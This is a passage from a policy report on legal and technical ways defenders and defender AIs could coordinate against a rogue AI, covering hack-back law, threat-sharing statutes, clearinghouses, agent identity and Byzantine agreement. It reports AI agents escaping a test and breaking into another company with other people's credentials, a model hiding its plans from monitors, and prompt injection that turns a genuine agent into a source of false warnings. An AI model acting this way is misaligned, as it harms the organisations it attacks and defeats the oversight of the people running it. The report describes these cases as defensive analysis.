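Vermeer nonetheless rates AI tools as more likely to work than the other two options, both of which are poor. Exploding nuclear weapons in space could damage electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but covering a tenth of the world's land might take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for a first strike. Shutting down the internet would also be very difficult. American organisations make up nine of the 12 operators of the root servers, which sit at the top of the system that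 turns website names into numerical addresses. But if those servers were shut down, an AI could use the numerical addresses directly, and people would lose a service they needed for their own defence.

All three options are speculative, and Vermeer's analysis leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre. Vermeer concludes that countries should plan a coordinated response before any crisis, so that local and national defenders could act quickly on their own territory. Acting within their own borders would also be easier to square with the law, since each defender could rely on its own country's courts and emergency powers.

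### Licences for private counter-attack

Some American politicians would rather let private defenders enter other people's systems themselves. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty bill, which Representative Tom Graves introduced in 2017 and again in 2019 but Congress did not pass, would have given hacking victims a defence against criminal charges if they entered other computers to identify an attacker or disrupt an attack. They would have had to notify the FBI first, and anyone they harmed could still have sued them.

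Even if it had, the bill would have done little for joint defence. It protected only victims and anyone acting at their direction, so the hospital could have called in other defenders, but a defender that acted on its own initiative would have had no protection. On an "intermediary", a computer that the attacker had taken over rather than the attacker's own, a victim could do only what was needed to trace the attack. The bakery's server is an intermediary, as most machines in a rogue AI's network would be, so the hospital would still have had no right to delete the rogue AI from it.

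That distinction addresses the oldest objection to hacking back, that the victim may hit the wrong target. Schneier (2026) argues in *Is “Hackback” Official US Cybersecurity Strategy?* that a computer that seems to be attacking may be under outside control, so its owner is a victim too. AI could make tracing faster, but a capable rogue AI could also plant false evidence. Two defender AIs that each mistook the other for the attacker might then attack each other at machine speed.

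A bolder proposal would revive letters of marque, the licences governments once gave private ships to attack enemy vessels. The US Constitution still lets Congress grant them. The National (2026) reports that a 2025 bill would have authorised the President to issue them to private companies, and in July 2026 Senator Mike Lee proposed the Cyber Letters of Marque and Reprisal Act. According to his office's *Lee Bill Authorizes American Hackers to Fight Foreign Cyberattacks*, private hackers would seize the assets of cartels, cybercriminals and foreign adversaries and split the profits with the government. Representative Tim Burchett introduced a version in the House.

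Paying private hackers out of what they seize would encourage them to pursue rich criminals, so few would go after a rogue AI with little money, however dangerous it was. A commentary for Aspen Digital, the Aspen Institute's technology programme, argues that private retaliation would weaken the state's monopoly on force and give foreign adversaries an excuse to keep doing the same.

The White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026) allows American companies that pass government vetting to spy on or disrupt the computers of foreign criminal groups. President Trump signed the memorandum on 12 August, creating a programme for private hacking without waiting for Congress. In March the White House had seemed to agree with the critics. Gizmodo reports that Thomas Lind, a White House cyber adviser, told a conference that month that the administration was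 "not interested in fighting pirates with pirates".

The memorandum controls these companies much more tightly than letters of marque would. Two directors, one from the Justice Department and one from the Department of Homeland Security, must review every operation and approve it in writing before it begins. They may not approve one that is likely to kill or seriously injure someone, or to amount to an armed attack under international law. A company that unintentionally hits a computer in the United States must stop and report it. The departments may also require a bond of at least $1 million, which the company forfeits if it breaks its contract.

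Companies still don't know how far the law protects them. Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), a law firm's guide to the programme, says it is unclear whether the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act's exemption for law enforcement covers contractors. If it doesn't, people whose computers a company damages could sue. The exemption also has no effect on other countries' laws, so a company could be prosecuted abroad, where the targets are, even if it carried out an approved operation perfectly. *Immunity May Not Protect Gov't-Backed Cyber Operators* (Weinstein, Podair and Saini, 2026) also questions whether immunity would protect the companies.

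The programme's operating procedures were due by 11 October 2026. Four days later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *US moves to staff leaders for industry-partnered offensive cyber program* that the administration was still laying the groundwork and had not settled how to pay or protect companies. The marque proposals had not become law, so in late 2026 an American company still had no general right to counter-attack on its own authority.

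The new programme could eventually help against a rogue AI, but only in limited cases. It covers any "foreign group" that commits cybercrime against American interests and is not part of a foreign government. A gang that deliberately released a hostile AI from abroad might fit that definition. An AI that no one controls any longer is hard to describe as a group, and one that started in an American laboratory is not obviously foreign. The programme would not have covered OpenAI's agents in July 2026, because they belonged to an American company and were attacking another American company.

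## What are defenders forbidden or afraid to tell one another?

The hospital's defender AI may not enter the bakery's server, but it can tell other defenders what it has seen on the hospital's machines. Together they may find an attack that none of them would notice alone. Some of this sharing is illegal. Companies also hold back much of what they could legally share because they fear lawsuits, regulators or the loss of their secrets.

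### Why fifty firms see more than one

Suppose 50 firms each record 4 suspicious events on a normal day, such as failed logins from unusual places. A rogue AI then begins probing all of them cautiously, adding 2 events a day at each firm. If the events occur independently and at a steady average rate, the daily counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) is the square root of the average. For one firm that is √4, or 2, so the attack raises its count by 1 standard deviation. The firm already sees 6 or more events on about one normal day in five, so the increase would not seem unusual.

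If the firms add up their counts, the normal total is 200 and its standard deviation is √200, or about 14. The attack adds 100 events, or about 7 standard deviations, which is far more than chance would plausibly produce.

A firm has to decide how many events should set off an alarm. If a single firm set the threshold at 10, it would get a false alarm about every four months but would catch this attack on only 8% of days. A threshold of 250 events across the whole group would catch the attack on more than 99% of days, with a false alarm less than once in five years.

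A pool of half the firms would still show an excess of 5 standard deviations, because the signal grows with the square root of the number of members. The assumption that the firms' counts are independent is a bigger weakness than missing members, because a faulty software update or a public holiday can raise the counts everywhere at once. If shared causes like these move all the counts together by about 10% from day to day, the pooled excess for all the firms drops from 7 standard deviations to about 4.

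For this test, each firm has to share only one count a day. The count contains nobody's messages, and firms can use cryptography to add up their counts without revealing each firm's number. But the total shows only that something is happening. To find and remove the rogue AI, the firms need to know which addresses it used, what programs it left behind and sometimes what its messages contained, and most of the legal trouble comes from sharing these details. Hugging Face and OpenAI needed details like these, an outside account and the name of a server, to work out that they were investigating the same incident.

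### Other people's messages

In the United States, the Wiretap Act makes it a crime to intercept the contents of messages as they travel, and the Stored Communications Act stops companies that offer email, messaging or storage to the public from disclosing the contents they hold. Both laws have exceptions for consent and for what a provider must do to protect its own rights or property. An email company can therefore inspect messages used to attack its own servers.

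The exception for self-protection is much less useful for protecting somebody else. Suppose the email company's defender AI notices that a customer's messages carry a rogue AI's instructions to machines at another firm. Those messages may not harm the email company, so it has no clear right under this exception to hand them to the victim. A separate emergency exception lets the company disclose them to the government, but not to other companies, if it believes in good faith that someone could otherwise die or suffer serious injury.

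The Stored Communications Act treats records about customers, such as who logged in and from which address, differently from the contents of communications. A provider may generally give these records to another company, but not to the government unless the customer consents, there is a legal order or another exception applies. In some cases, a provider may therefore warn a competitor more freely than the police.

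A cautious lawyer is likely to advise a company to share less than these laws allow. It is not always clear whether data counts as contents or records, or whether sharing it protects the company or someone else, and customers can sue over mistakes. The simplest advice is to share nothing that came from a customer's account, even though the law would often allow the company to pass on the attacker's address.

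### European data protection

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, which can include an internet address. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in the Breyer case that even a temporary address can be personal data if a website's operator has a legal way to have the user identified. Security companies constantly warn one another by exchanging lists of attacking addresses, and the GDPR may apply to those lists. It is less likely to apply to the digital fingerprint of a hostile program, which usually doesn't identify anyone.

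The GDPR does not forbid companies to exchange lists of IP addresses that have attacked them. Recital 49, in the regulation's explanatory preamble, recognises network security as a "legitimate interest", one of the legal grounds for using personal data. Its examples include preventing unauthorised access and stopping the spread of malicious code. The use must be strictly necessary and proportionate, and the company must weigh its interest against those of the people concerned. Sending another firm the addresses that attacked a server would probably pass this test, but sending a month of everyone's traffic in case some of it proved useful probably would not.

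Sending personal data out of the EU requires a further legal basis. The European Commission has approved some countries as safe destinations, and since 2023 it has allowed transfers to American companies that join a certified scheme. For many other recipients, the sender first needs a contract with standard privacy terms. The GDPR also has exceptions, including one for important reasons of public interest, but European regulators interpret them narrowly and do not accept them for routine sharing. Two defenders that meet for the first time during an attack are unlikely to have such a contract ready.

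The largest fines are €20 million or 4% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Lawyers therefore tend to want a written assessment before any data leaves the company. A company could write one in advance for a few kinds of data, such as addresses used in attacks, and let its defender AI share those kinds without asking again. This would remove much of the delay without any change to the law.

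### Secrets and the fear of blame

A company is free to reveal its own trade secrets, but the law protects them only while it takes reasonable steps to keep them secret, so a careless warning could end the protection of a valuable secret. An AI developer that wants to explain how an attacker got past its filters may have to describe how the filters work. Contracts often forbid it to reveal its customers' secrets.

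The law forbids defenders from sharing classified information with people who lack security clearance. An intelligence agency may know about an attack because it is spying on the attacker, and its staff can go to prison for telling people without clearance. The agency can often release part of what it knows, such as the address of a hostile server, without revealing how it found the server. The recipient must then decide whether to block the address on the agency's word alone, which is harder for a foreign company or one that distrusts the agency.

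Fear of blame probably discourages more sharing than outright prohibition does, though this is hard to measure. A company that reports a flaw in its systems creates evidence that it knew about the flaw, and a customer later harmed by it may ask why the company hadn't fixed it. In *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*, Pape (2026) reports a cybersecurity lawyer's warning that a bank could expose itself to regulators or lawsuits by reporting flaws to Gold Eagle, a US government clearinghouse.

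In November 2026, President Trump's AI task force discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical businesses could report attacks without fear of legal consequences, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. CNA also reported that AI developers disclosed several of the year's escapes by AI agents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Fear of blame could explain some of those delays, but OpenAI was slow to warn Hugging Face mainly because it hadn't recognised what its agents were doing.

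### What the 2015 Act changes

Congress tried to remove many of these worries with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The Act, which appears in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, lets companies exchange "cyber threat indicators" and defensive measures with one another and with the government. An indicator is information that describes a threat, such as a hostile address, a method of attack or a flaw in a program. Companies may do this "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which overrides the American wiretap and stored-communications rules but not European ones.

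The Act also lets a company monitor and defend its own systems, and another organisation's systems with written consent. Without that consent, the Act does not allow the hospital to enter the bakery's server. The hospital may still send the bakery a description of the rogue AI, which the bakery may use in its own defences.

The U.S. Code requires courts to promptly dismiss lawsuits over monitoring or sharing that complies with the Act, but reports to the government are protected only if the company uses the prescribed route. Journalists and competitors cannot obtain shared indicators through freedom-of-information requests. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, in *President Trump Approves Short-Term Renewal Of CISA 2015* (2025), a company also does not lose trade-secret protection or legal privilege by sharing information under the Act. However, the Act leaves existing contracts in force,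 so a promise of confidentiality to a customer may still prevent a company from warning others.

Regulators may not use shared indicators to take action against a company's "lawful" activities, although they may use them when writing new security rules. The word "lawful" may partly explain the warning to banks. If a bank reports a flaw that breaches a security rule, it could argue that the Act protects the report, but it could not be sure of winning.

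The main privacy condition is that, before sharing information, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless it is directly related to the threat. A person or a program can check the indicator, so a defender AI could do this within seconds. The rule still lets some personal information through. The name on a hijacked account may be directly related to the attack, and a company doesn't have to remove personal details it has failed to recognise.

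The evidence suggests that participants have followed this rule. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that recent reviews by inspectors general found no personal information shared in violation of the Act. Biometric Update's *Will Congress reaffirm US cyber threat sharing framework before it's too late* reports that a 2025 government audit also found that seven leading agencies had fully carried out the Act's requirements, including the removal of personal data. These reviews tested compliance, so they don't show whether the rule is strict enough.

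It is harder to tell how much the Act has improved defence. The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026), credits it with strengthening the response to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed group that attacked American telephone networks. Companies and the FBI worked together to contain the group in the United States and sent information to 80 other countries. The firm advises companies that benefit from the Act, and nobody can say how much of this sharing would have happened without it.

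The Congressional Research Service points out that the Act does not specifically mention artificial intelligence. This probably matters little once a rogue AI breaks into a network, because the break-in is a cyber threat whoever or whatever carries it out. It is less clear whether the Act covers evidence found before a break-in. If a developer's tests show that a model hides its plans from its monitors, other developers may badly need to know, but a description of that behaviour may not count as a cyber threat indicator.

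The Act also creates no duty to share a warning or to act on one, and no one can sue a company for declining to take part. Other laws require some companies to report incidents. Where none applies, a company runs no risk under the Act by keeping quiet, but sharing carries at least a small risk of breaking one of the Act's conditions.

### A law that keeps expiring

Congress gave the Act a ten-year life and has struggled to renew it.

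| Period | Status of the 2015 Act |
|---|---|
| December 2015 to 30 September 2025 | In force |
| 1 October to 12 November 2025 | Lapsed during a government shutdown |
| 12 November 2025 to 30 January 2026 | In force under a short extension |
| End of January to 3 February 2026 | Lapsed again |
| 3 February to 30 September 2026 | In force, under a renewal that also covered the period since September 2025 |
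| 1 October to 11 December 2026 | In force under a stopgap funding law |

When the Act first lapsed, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025), a briefing from another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, advised companies to examine at once whether they could continue sharing information. Most of the sharing was still legal, but companies had lost the guarantee that a court would dismiss a lawsuit over it, along with the antitrust exemption and the limits on regulators. *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses*, a briefing on the legal site Mondaq, warned that the uncertainty might discourage sharing.

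The lapse seems to have had limited effect on how much companies shared, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September*. Companies may have expected Congress to restore the law soon. Those that kept sharing were lucky that the February renewal applied retroactively, since they could not have known it would. A longer gap might have done more harm.

Short extensions may also do damage by creating uncertainty. CNAS's *America’s AI Cyber Defense Gap Needs Congress to Act* (2026), from an American think tank, argues that repeated expiry undermines the certainty that companies and agencies need to modernise sharing for AI threats. This seems especially plausible for defender AIs, because a company that builds an automatic link between its AI and a competitor's will want to know that it can use the link for years, whereas a security analyst can stop emailing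 a contact the day the law lapses.

Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the Act, has blocked a long renewal because he wants it to address his concerns about free speech, according to Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026). The House's version of the annual defence bill would extend the Act to 2035. It would also add a definition of AI and cover the use of AI for cybersecurity, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*. But after the November elections, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) described the bill's future as uncertain.

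In early December the Act was still due to expire on the 11th. The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* reported that negotiators were discussing another stopgap funding law, to last until late March. All three previous extensions of the Act were attached to funding bills, so this one could extend it too, but that was not guaranteed.

### What rival AI developers may discuss

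Competition law also restricts what rival AI developers may tell one another, but the 2015 Act gives them a fairly broad exemption for security. Companies may exchange threat indicators, or help each other prevent, investigate or reduce a cyber threat, without breaking antitrust law. OpenAI could therefore tell Anthropic which methods its escaped agents had used and which addresses they had worked from.

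The exemption does not cover price information, customer lists or plans for future competition, some of which might appear in a full account of an incident. For example, a report on an unreleased model that broke out during a test could reveal what the model can do and when its developer hopes to sell it. The developer can usually avoid this by describing the attack and leaving out the launch plans. Competition lawyers also commonly advise rivals to agree on a written agenda, bring a lawyer to the meeting and send sensitive data to a neutral body, which is sensible for a monthly meeting but difficult to arrange in the first hour of an attack.

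Joint action is riskier than sharing information. Suppose one developer discovers that a customer's account is running a rogue AI and warns the others. Each of them may review the evidence and decide on its own to close that customer's accounts. But if they agree with one another to refuse the customer, the agreement may look like a boycott, which the Act's exemption does not cover. A court might well find the agreement reasonable, but probably not until long after the emergency.

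The 2015 Act does not protect an agreement to slow development or withhold products, because such an agreement limits what customers can buy, whereas a warning only gives other companies information. The main American antitrust law, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and good intentions are a weak defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' society defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court ruled that competitors could not justify the ban by claiming that competition itself was dangerous.

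AI developers could argue that a short pause on one model with a proven flaw is much narrower than a ban on bidding across a profession, and that courts often accept common safety standards that leave companies free to compete. A lawyer could not promise that a court would agree. Developers have safer ways to reach the same result. Each may delay its own model without consulting the others, and all of them may ask the government to order a pause. Congress could also pass an exemption for agreements to pause.

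### Where the warnings go

Many industries, including banking, health care and electricity, have information sharing and analysis centres, which collect warnings from members and pass them to the rest. Members typically send addresses used by attackers, samples of malware and accounts of attacks. The centre can leave out the victim's name, which eases the fear of blame. But each centre serves one industry, and a rogue AI may operate across several, so a warning about the bakery's server might reach other food companies well before it reached a hospital.

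The US government also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, in which members' computers exchange indicators directly and in real time. Defender AIs could use a system like this without much change. Companies may contribute indicators, but most come from government agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The system therefore differs from the pool in the example, where every firm contributes its count every day.

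AI developers have their own channel in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to share information about weaknesses in AI models, threats and worrying capabilities. This could include signs of dangerous behaviour that a cyber feed has no category for. But only companies that develop frontier models can join, so hospitals and most other likely victims depend on a member to pass warnings on.

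The newest American channel is Gold Eagle, which the White House launched on 14 July 2026, a day after the attack on Hugging Face ended. It deals with software flaws. The Treasury Department houses it, with support from the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Reports come in through VINCE, a website that Carnegie Mellon University runs. Gold Eagle uses AI to check them and remove duplicates, and then government and industry engineers decide which flaws to fix first. According to Steptoe's *Gold Eagle AI-Powered Vulnerability Coordination and Remediation Platform Takes Flight*, people can report anonymously, which should help those who fear blame.

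Gold Eagle does not handle attacks in progress. The law firm Wiley says on Mondaq that companies should report those through existing channels. In the July incident, Gold Eagle might have warned other Artifactory users about the flaw OpenAI's agents found in that software, but it was not designed to tell Hugging Face who was inside its servers. Wiley also advises companies to check whether the 2015 Act covers what they send and, where it may not, to look for protection in the contract governing their participation. A senior White House official told The Record that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the Act expire.

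Security experts doubt that Gold Eagle can do all of its job. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, said that the Carnegie Mellon team has too few analysts for a programme of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months without more funding. Researchers around the world will also keep reporting flaws directly to software makers. She still thinks a clearinghouse that checked reports and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if the government ran it well.

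Gold Eagle is part of the Treasury, which may discourage the banks it most wants to attract. The Treasury also includes the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, so a national bank that reports a flaw to Gold Eagle is reporting it to its regulator's parent department. Moussouris adds that researchers and software makers have spent decades building trust with Carnegie Mellon and have working relationships with CISA, while the Treasury has neither that history nor experience coordinating repairs.

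A central store of unrepaired flaws would also attract attackers. A rogue AI that broke into it could learn how to enter thousands of systems before their owners had fixed them. At the launch, officials told The Record that they were still building a way to distribute the flaws without leaks. FedScoop's *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* reports that an intruder got into systems at another part of the Treasury, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, in November. That breach did not involve Gold Eagle, but a bank could reasonably consider it when deciding whether to send the Treasury a list of its weak points.

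## How can defender AIs recognise one another in a crisis?

A warning is useful only if the defender receiving it can tell whether to trust it. When people at OpenAI and Hugging Face compared traces in July 2026, the two companies already had a business relationship. Two defender AIs that have never dealt with each other may have only minutes to decide whether to trust each other, and a rogue AI has a strong incentive to pose as one of them.

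### Four questions about a stranger

Suppose a power company's defender AI receives a message from an unknown agent that claims to belong to the contractor maintaining the company's substations. The agent reports that a rogue AI is using a network link to reach the substations, and asks the defender to cut the link at once. Cutting the link could prevent a blackout if the report is true, but if it is false, the control room would lose its readings from the substations, which may be what an attacker wants.

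A defender AI needs to know whose agent is contacting it, which model that agent is running, who authorised the request, and whether the agent is still loyal to its principal.

Digital signatures help with the first question. The contractor creates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it shares. The defender sends the agent a new random number each time, and the agent signs it with the private key, so an attacker can't reuse an old signature. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can produce it. This is a form of authentication, or checking who or what a party is. The check works only if the defender already has the contractor's real public key or trusts somebody who vouches for it.

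The defender can check which model the agent is running by asking for attestation, which is signed evidence, usually from hardware, of the software or model on a machine. As the machine starts, a security chip records a fingerprint of each program that loads, and the operator can include the model's files. The chip signs the fingerprints, and the defender compares them with those of approved versions. Any change to a program changes its fingerprint. The defender has to trust the chip's maker and know which fingerprints to expect. A contractor that runs its agent on an old computer may also have no suitable chip.

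A delegation token, which addresses the third question, is a signed digital permit in which a principal allows a specific agent to do specific things for a limited time. It supports authorisation, the process of deciding what an identified party may do. The token can prove that the contractor allows its agent to request a disconnection, but the power company still decides whether to grant the request.

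No tool can establish whether an agent is really working for the defenders. A signature proves that the agent can use a key, attestation identifies the software that loaded, and a token proves that somebody gave permission earlier. An agent can pass all three checks after an attacker has taken control of it. One common method is prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads, such as an email. The model's files stay the same, so their fingerprints still match those of the approved version. Attestation also doesn't detect a hidden aim that the approved model acquired in training.

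The agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to OpenAI and ran on models that OpenAI had chosen. Flawless signatures and attestation would have confirmed both facts during the attack. A token limited to OpenAI's test would have shown that the agents were not authorised to access Hugging Face, but they probably would not have presented it, since they had other people's login details.

### A request to cut the link

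The power company's defender can run six checks. An attacker might try to pass them by using a key stolen from the contractor or by injecting instructions into the contractor's genuine agent.

| Check by the power company | Attacker with a stolen key | Attacker who injects instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Can the agent sign a new random number? | Passes | Passes |
| Is it on the list of trusted agents, with a valid key? | Passes until somebody reports the theft | Passes |
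| Is the approved model running? | Fails, unless the attacker also controls the contractor's machine | Passes |
| Does a delegation token cover this request? | Passes if the thief also took a token or can sign new ones | Passes if the agent's normal duties include such requests |
| Do the power company's own rules allow the action? | Passes if they allow it for this contractor | Passes if they allow it for this contractor |
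| Do the power company's own logs show an attack? | Passes if the attacker sends hostile traffic over the link | Passes if the attacker sends hostile traffic over the link |

Keys are often easy to steal. In *Back to the Future*, two specialists at NIST, the American standards agency, warn that people often leave agents' keys and tokens unprotected in settings files and logs. Many of the tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone holding them can use. A newer method, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, ties a token to a private key, so a thief who copies only the token can't use it. Storing the private key in a security chip makes it harder to copy, but an intruder who controls the machine may still be able to make the chip sign things.

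Prompt injection lets an attacker trigger a false warning without stealing anything. The attacker could send the contractor a repair request with hidden text claiming that the substation link is compromised and that the power company must cut it. If the contractor's agent treats the text as true, it will pass on the false warning with a genuine signature from an approved model.

The last check is the most useful because it doesn't depend on the agent's honesty. The defender can ask the agent for the address the rogue AI is using, the time it appeared and the fingerprint of any program it left behind. If the defender finds the same traces in its own logs, the agent's identity matters much less. An attacker who wants the link cut could plant those traces, but planting them takes more work than sending a message and may expose the attacker.

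Passing the checks is also weaker evidence that a request is genuine when attackers send many false ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of genuine requests and 10% of false ones pass. If half of all requests are genuine, one that passes has a 90% chance of being genuine. If attackers send nine false requests for every genuine one, that chance falls to 50%.

Stricter checks would reject more real allies. For example, a contractor might switch to an unapproved open-weight model during a crisis because a provider's safeguards mistook its staff for attackers, as happened to Hugging Face. Its agent would then fail attestation when others needed its warning.

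### Proposals for identifying agents

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an ID for each instance of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session or one running agent. The ID combines a unique identifier with information such as the developer's description of the system, a record of past incidents and the IDs of any agents that created the instance or that it created. These links between agents could help defenders trace a swarm back to its source. In one of the paper's scenarios, an agent creates helper agents with several providers to make scam phone calls, and investigators follow the links from the helpers to the original agent and its user.

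An ID system has to prevent three kinds of fraud. Chan and colleagues suggest encrypted connections to stop attackers from altering an ID on its way to the recipient, digital signatures to stop them from inventing an ID and claiming that a trusted company issued it, and a cryptographic link between the ID and the agent's output to stop them from attaching a real ID to a different agent. They note that an ID can pass all these checks and still contain mistakes. They also don't settle how IDs would work for people who run their own agents, as many attackers would. Their argument for IDs relies on hypothetical scenarios, and they recommend only limited experiments, in which agents without IDs could still use services.

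IDs could also help a defender stop one agent without blocking others. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares these IDs to the process numbers that let an operating system stop one program and leave the rest running. An internet address may not single out one agent, so blocking the address could shut out the contractor's honest agents too.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) focuses on who gave an agent its authority. It extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards behind buttons like "sign in with Google". The system uses three tokens. One identifies the human user, one identifies the agent, and the third is a delegation token that the user signs. The delegation token refers to the other two, lists what the agent may do, and can include an expiry time and an address for checking whether the user has withdrawn permission.

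With this system, the contractor's manager could sign a token that lets one agent report threats and request disconnections until six o'clock. The power company's defender would check all three tokens, and the contractor's agent would check that it was really talking to the power company. South and colleagues call for this two-way check whenever agents work together. Without it, in their example, a fake hospital agent could submit fraudulent claims to an insurer's agent, or the insurer's agent could reject valid claims because it doubts the sender.

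One proposal is for an agent to pass on its own limits when it asks another agent for help. The second agent would restate those limits as precise rules, such as read-only access to two columns of a database, and someone would approve the rules before work began. This should prevent some misunderstandings, but the first agent still relies on the second to follow the rules.

If a login company such as Google handled every exchange between agents, it could track which agents deal with one another, and it would be a single point of failure in an attack. South and colleagues describe an alternative called verifiable credentials. Two agents can check these without a central provider and reveal only the facts a task requires. However, withdrawing the credentials on a large scale needs more engineering. The paper illustrates its design with example uses rather than a trial.

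A real emergency would often involve longer chains of permission than OAuth was built for. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the standards, explains that OAuth assumes a human is present to consent and permission passes in a single step from one program to another. In the power company's case, permission might pass from the contractor's manager to the contractor's agent, then to the defender and finally to the program that controls the link. If the agent reuses the manager's token, the defender and the link's program can't tell the agent from the manager. Newer "on-behalf-of" tokens list the person and the agent separately. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (Nagabhushanaradhya, 2025) proposes a standard that would combine such chains with agent identity and attestation.

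Two protocols that agents already use give them a common way to communicate, but neither can establish that an agent is loyal. The Model Context Protocol, which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects agents to tools and data. In January 2025 South and colleagues criticised it for offering communication and optional access controls but not full identity management. The protocol has since adopted OAuth as its main way of authorising access. Google's Agent2Agent protocol, which the Linux Foundation now runs, lets an agent publish a card that lists its skills and the login methods it accepts.

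American standards work is at an early stage. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how agents should prove their authority, what strong authentication would look like for an agent, and how to issue and withdraw its keys. One proposed use is AI agents that analyse security data and act on it. But the project will begin with agents inside a single organisation and leave out "external agents from untrusted sources", and the power company would see the contractor's agent as one of these.

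Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. In November 2026 NIST had not yet demonstrated a system and was still inviting comments on the project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" is short for "super intelligence"). The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) summarises companies' responses to a related NIST inquiry. Several companies wanted unique credentials for each agent and a way to withdraw them at machine speed. The web company GoDaddy proposed an Agent Name Service tied to internet domain names, which would let the power company look up an agent under the contractor's web address.

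Allied security agencies have issued guidance for companies in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). According to TechInformed, the agencies ask operators to keep a registry of trusted agents, make both ends of each connection prove their identity, and refuse any agent or key missing from the registry. This is good advice for a company's everyday network. In a crisis, it would also shut out an unregistered agent that could help, so companies that may need each other's help would have to exchange keys beforehand.

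OAuth and OpenID Connect have worked on a huge scale for years, but mostly between parties that set up their connection in advance. Nobody has shown that they can help defenders with no prior connection recognise one another during a large attack.

### Agreeing when some members are traitors

Some actions work only if several defenders take them together. If the power company cuts its link but a phone company leaves another route open, the rogue AI can carry on. The defenders therefore need to agree on a plan even though some of them may secretly be working for the attacker.

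*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this problem in terms of an army. A commander sends an order to his lieutenants, and any of them, including the commander, may be a traitor. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

Three participants can't reliably agree on an action using unsigned messages if one of them may be a traitor. Lecture notes from Imperial College London show this by comparing two cases involving a commander and two lieutenants, who here become a leading defender and defenders A and B. In the first case, the leader is loyal and tells both to cut a link, but B is a traitor and tells A that the leader ordered it to wait. In the second, the leader is the traitor and tells A to cut and B to wait, and B reports its order truthfully. A receives the same messages in both cases,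 so it can't tell which of the other two is the traitor.

A receives the same messages in both cases. It has to cut the link in the first case, because the leader is loyal, so it will also cut the link in the second. By the same reasoning, B obeys the order it received and waits, so the two loyal defenders act differently.

With unsigned messages, a group can tolerate f traitors only if it has at least 3f + 1 members. Ten defenders can tolerate three traitors among them, while tolerating four requires 13 defenders. In the original procedure, participants repeatedly tell one another what they have heard. For ten defenders, three of them traitors, this takes four rounds and 3,609 messages, which is easy for computers on a healthy network but harder on one that an attacker is flooding.

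Signatures solve the problem for three participants. In the first case, B can't forge an order to wait in the leader's name, so A cuts the link. In the second, A and B compare the two contradictory orders the leader signed, see that the leader is a traitor, and fall back on an agreed default, such as waiting. With signatures, the loyal members can agree on the leader's order however many traitors there are, so even if eight of ten defenders are traitors, the other two will do the same thing.

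This result assumes that messages between loyal defenders arrive within a known time, so the defenders can treat silence as a sign that no message is coming. But during an attack, a loyal defender may seem silent because the network is slow. If delays have no known limit, signatures alone no longer let the defenders avoid the 3f + 1 rule.

A group of ten defenders can tolerate three traitors, but a group of nine can't. With ten, the three traitors might never answer, so the group can't wait for more than seven signatures. Any two sets of seven share at least four members. At most three of those are traitors, so at least one is loyal and won't sign contradictory plans. With nine, the group could wait for only six signatures. Two sets of six might share only three members, all of them traitors, who could sign one plan with the first set and a contradictory plan with the second.

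Even ten defenders can't be sure of reaching a decision on time. Michael Fischer, Nancy Lynch and Michael Paterson proved in 1985 that if messages can take arbitrarily long, no procedure without randomness can guarantee a decision when even one participant might crash. Working systems use randomness or assume that the network will eventually deliver messages promptly. An attacker who keeps disrupting the network can still delay loyal defenders' decisions, though it may not be able to make them contradict one another.

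Defenders can agree on the wrong plan. If forged logs fool all ten defenders, they will cut the wrong link. If each defender votes on its own evidence, the loyal defenders also need to be a majority, whether or not they sign their votes.

### Fake members and identical ones

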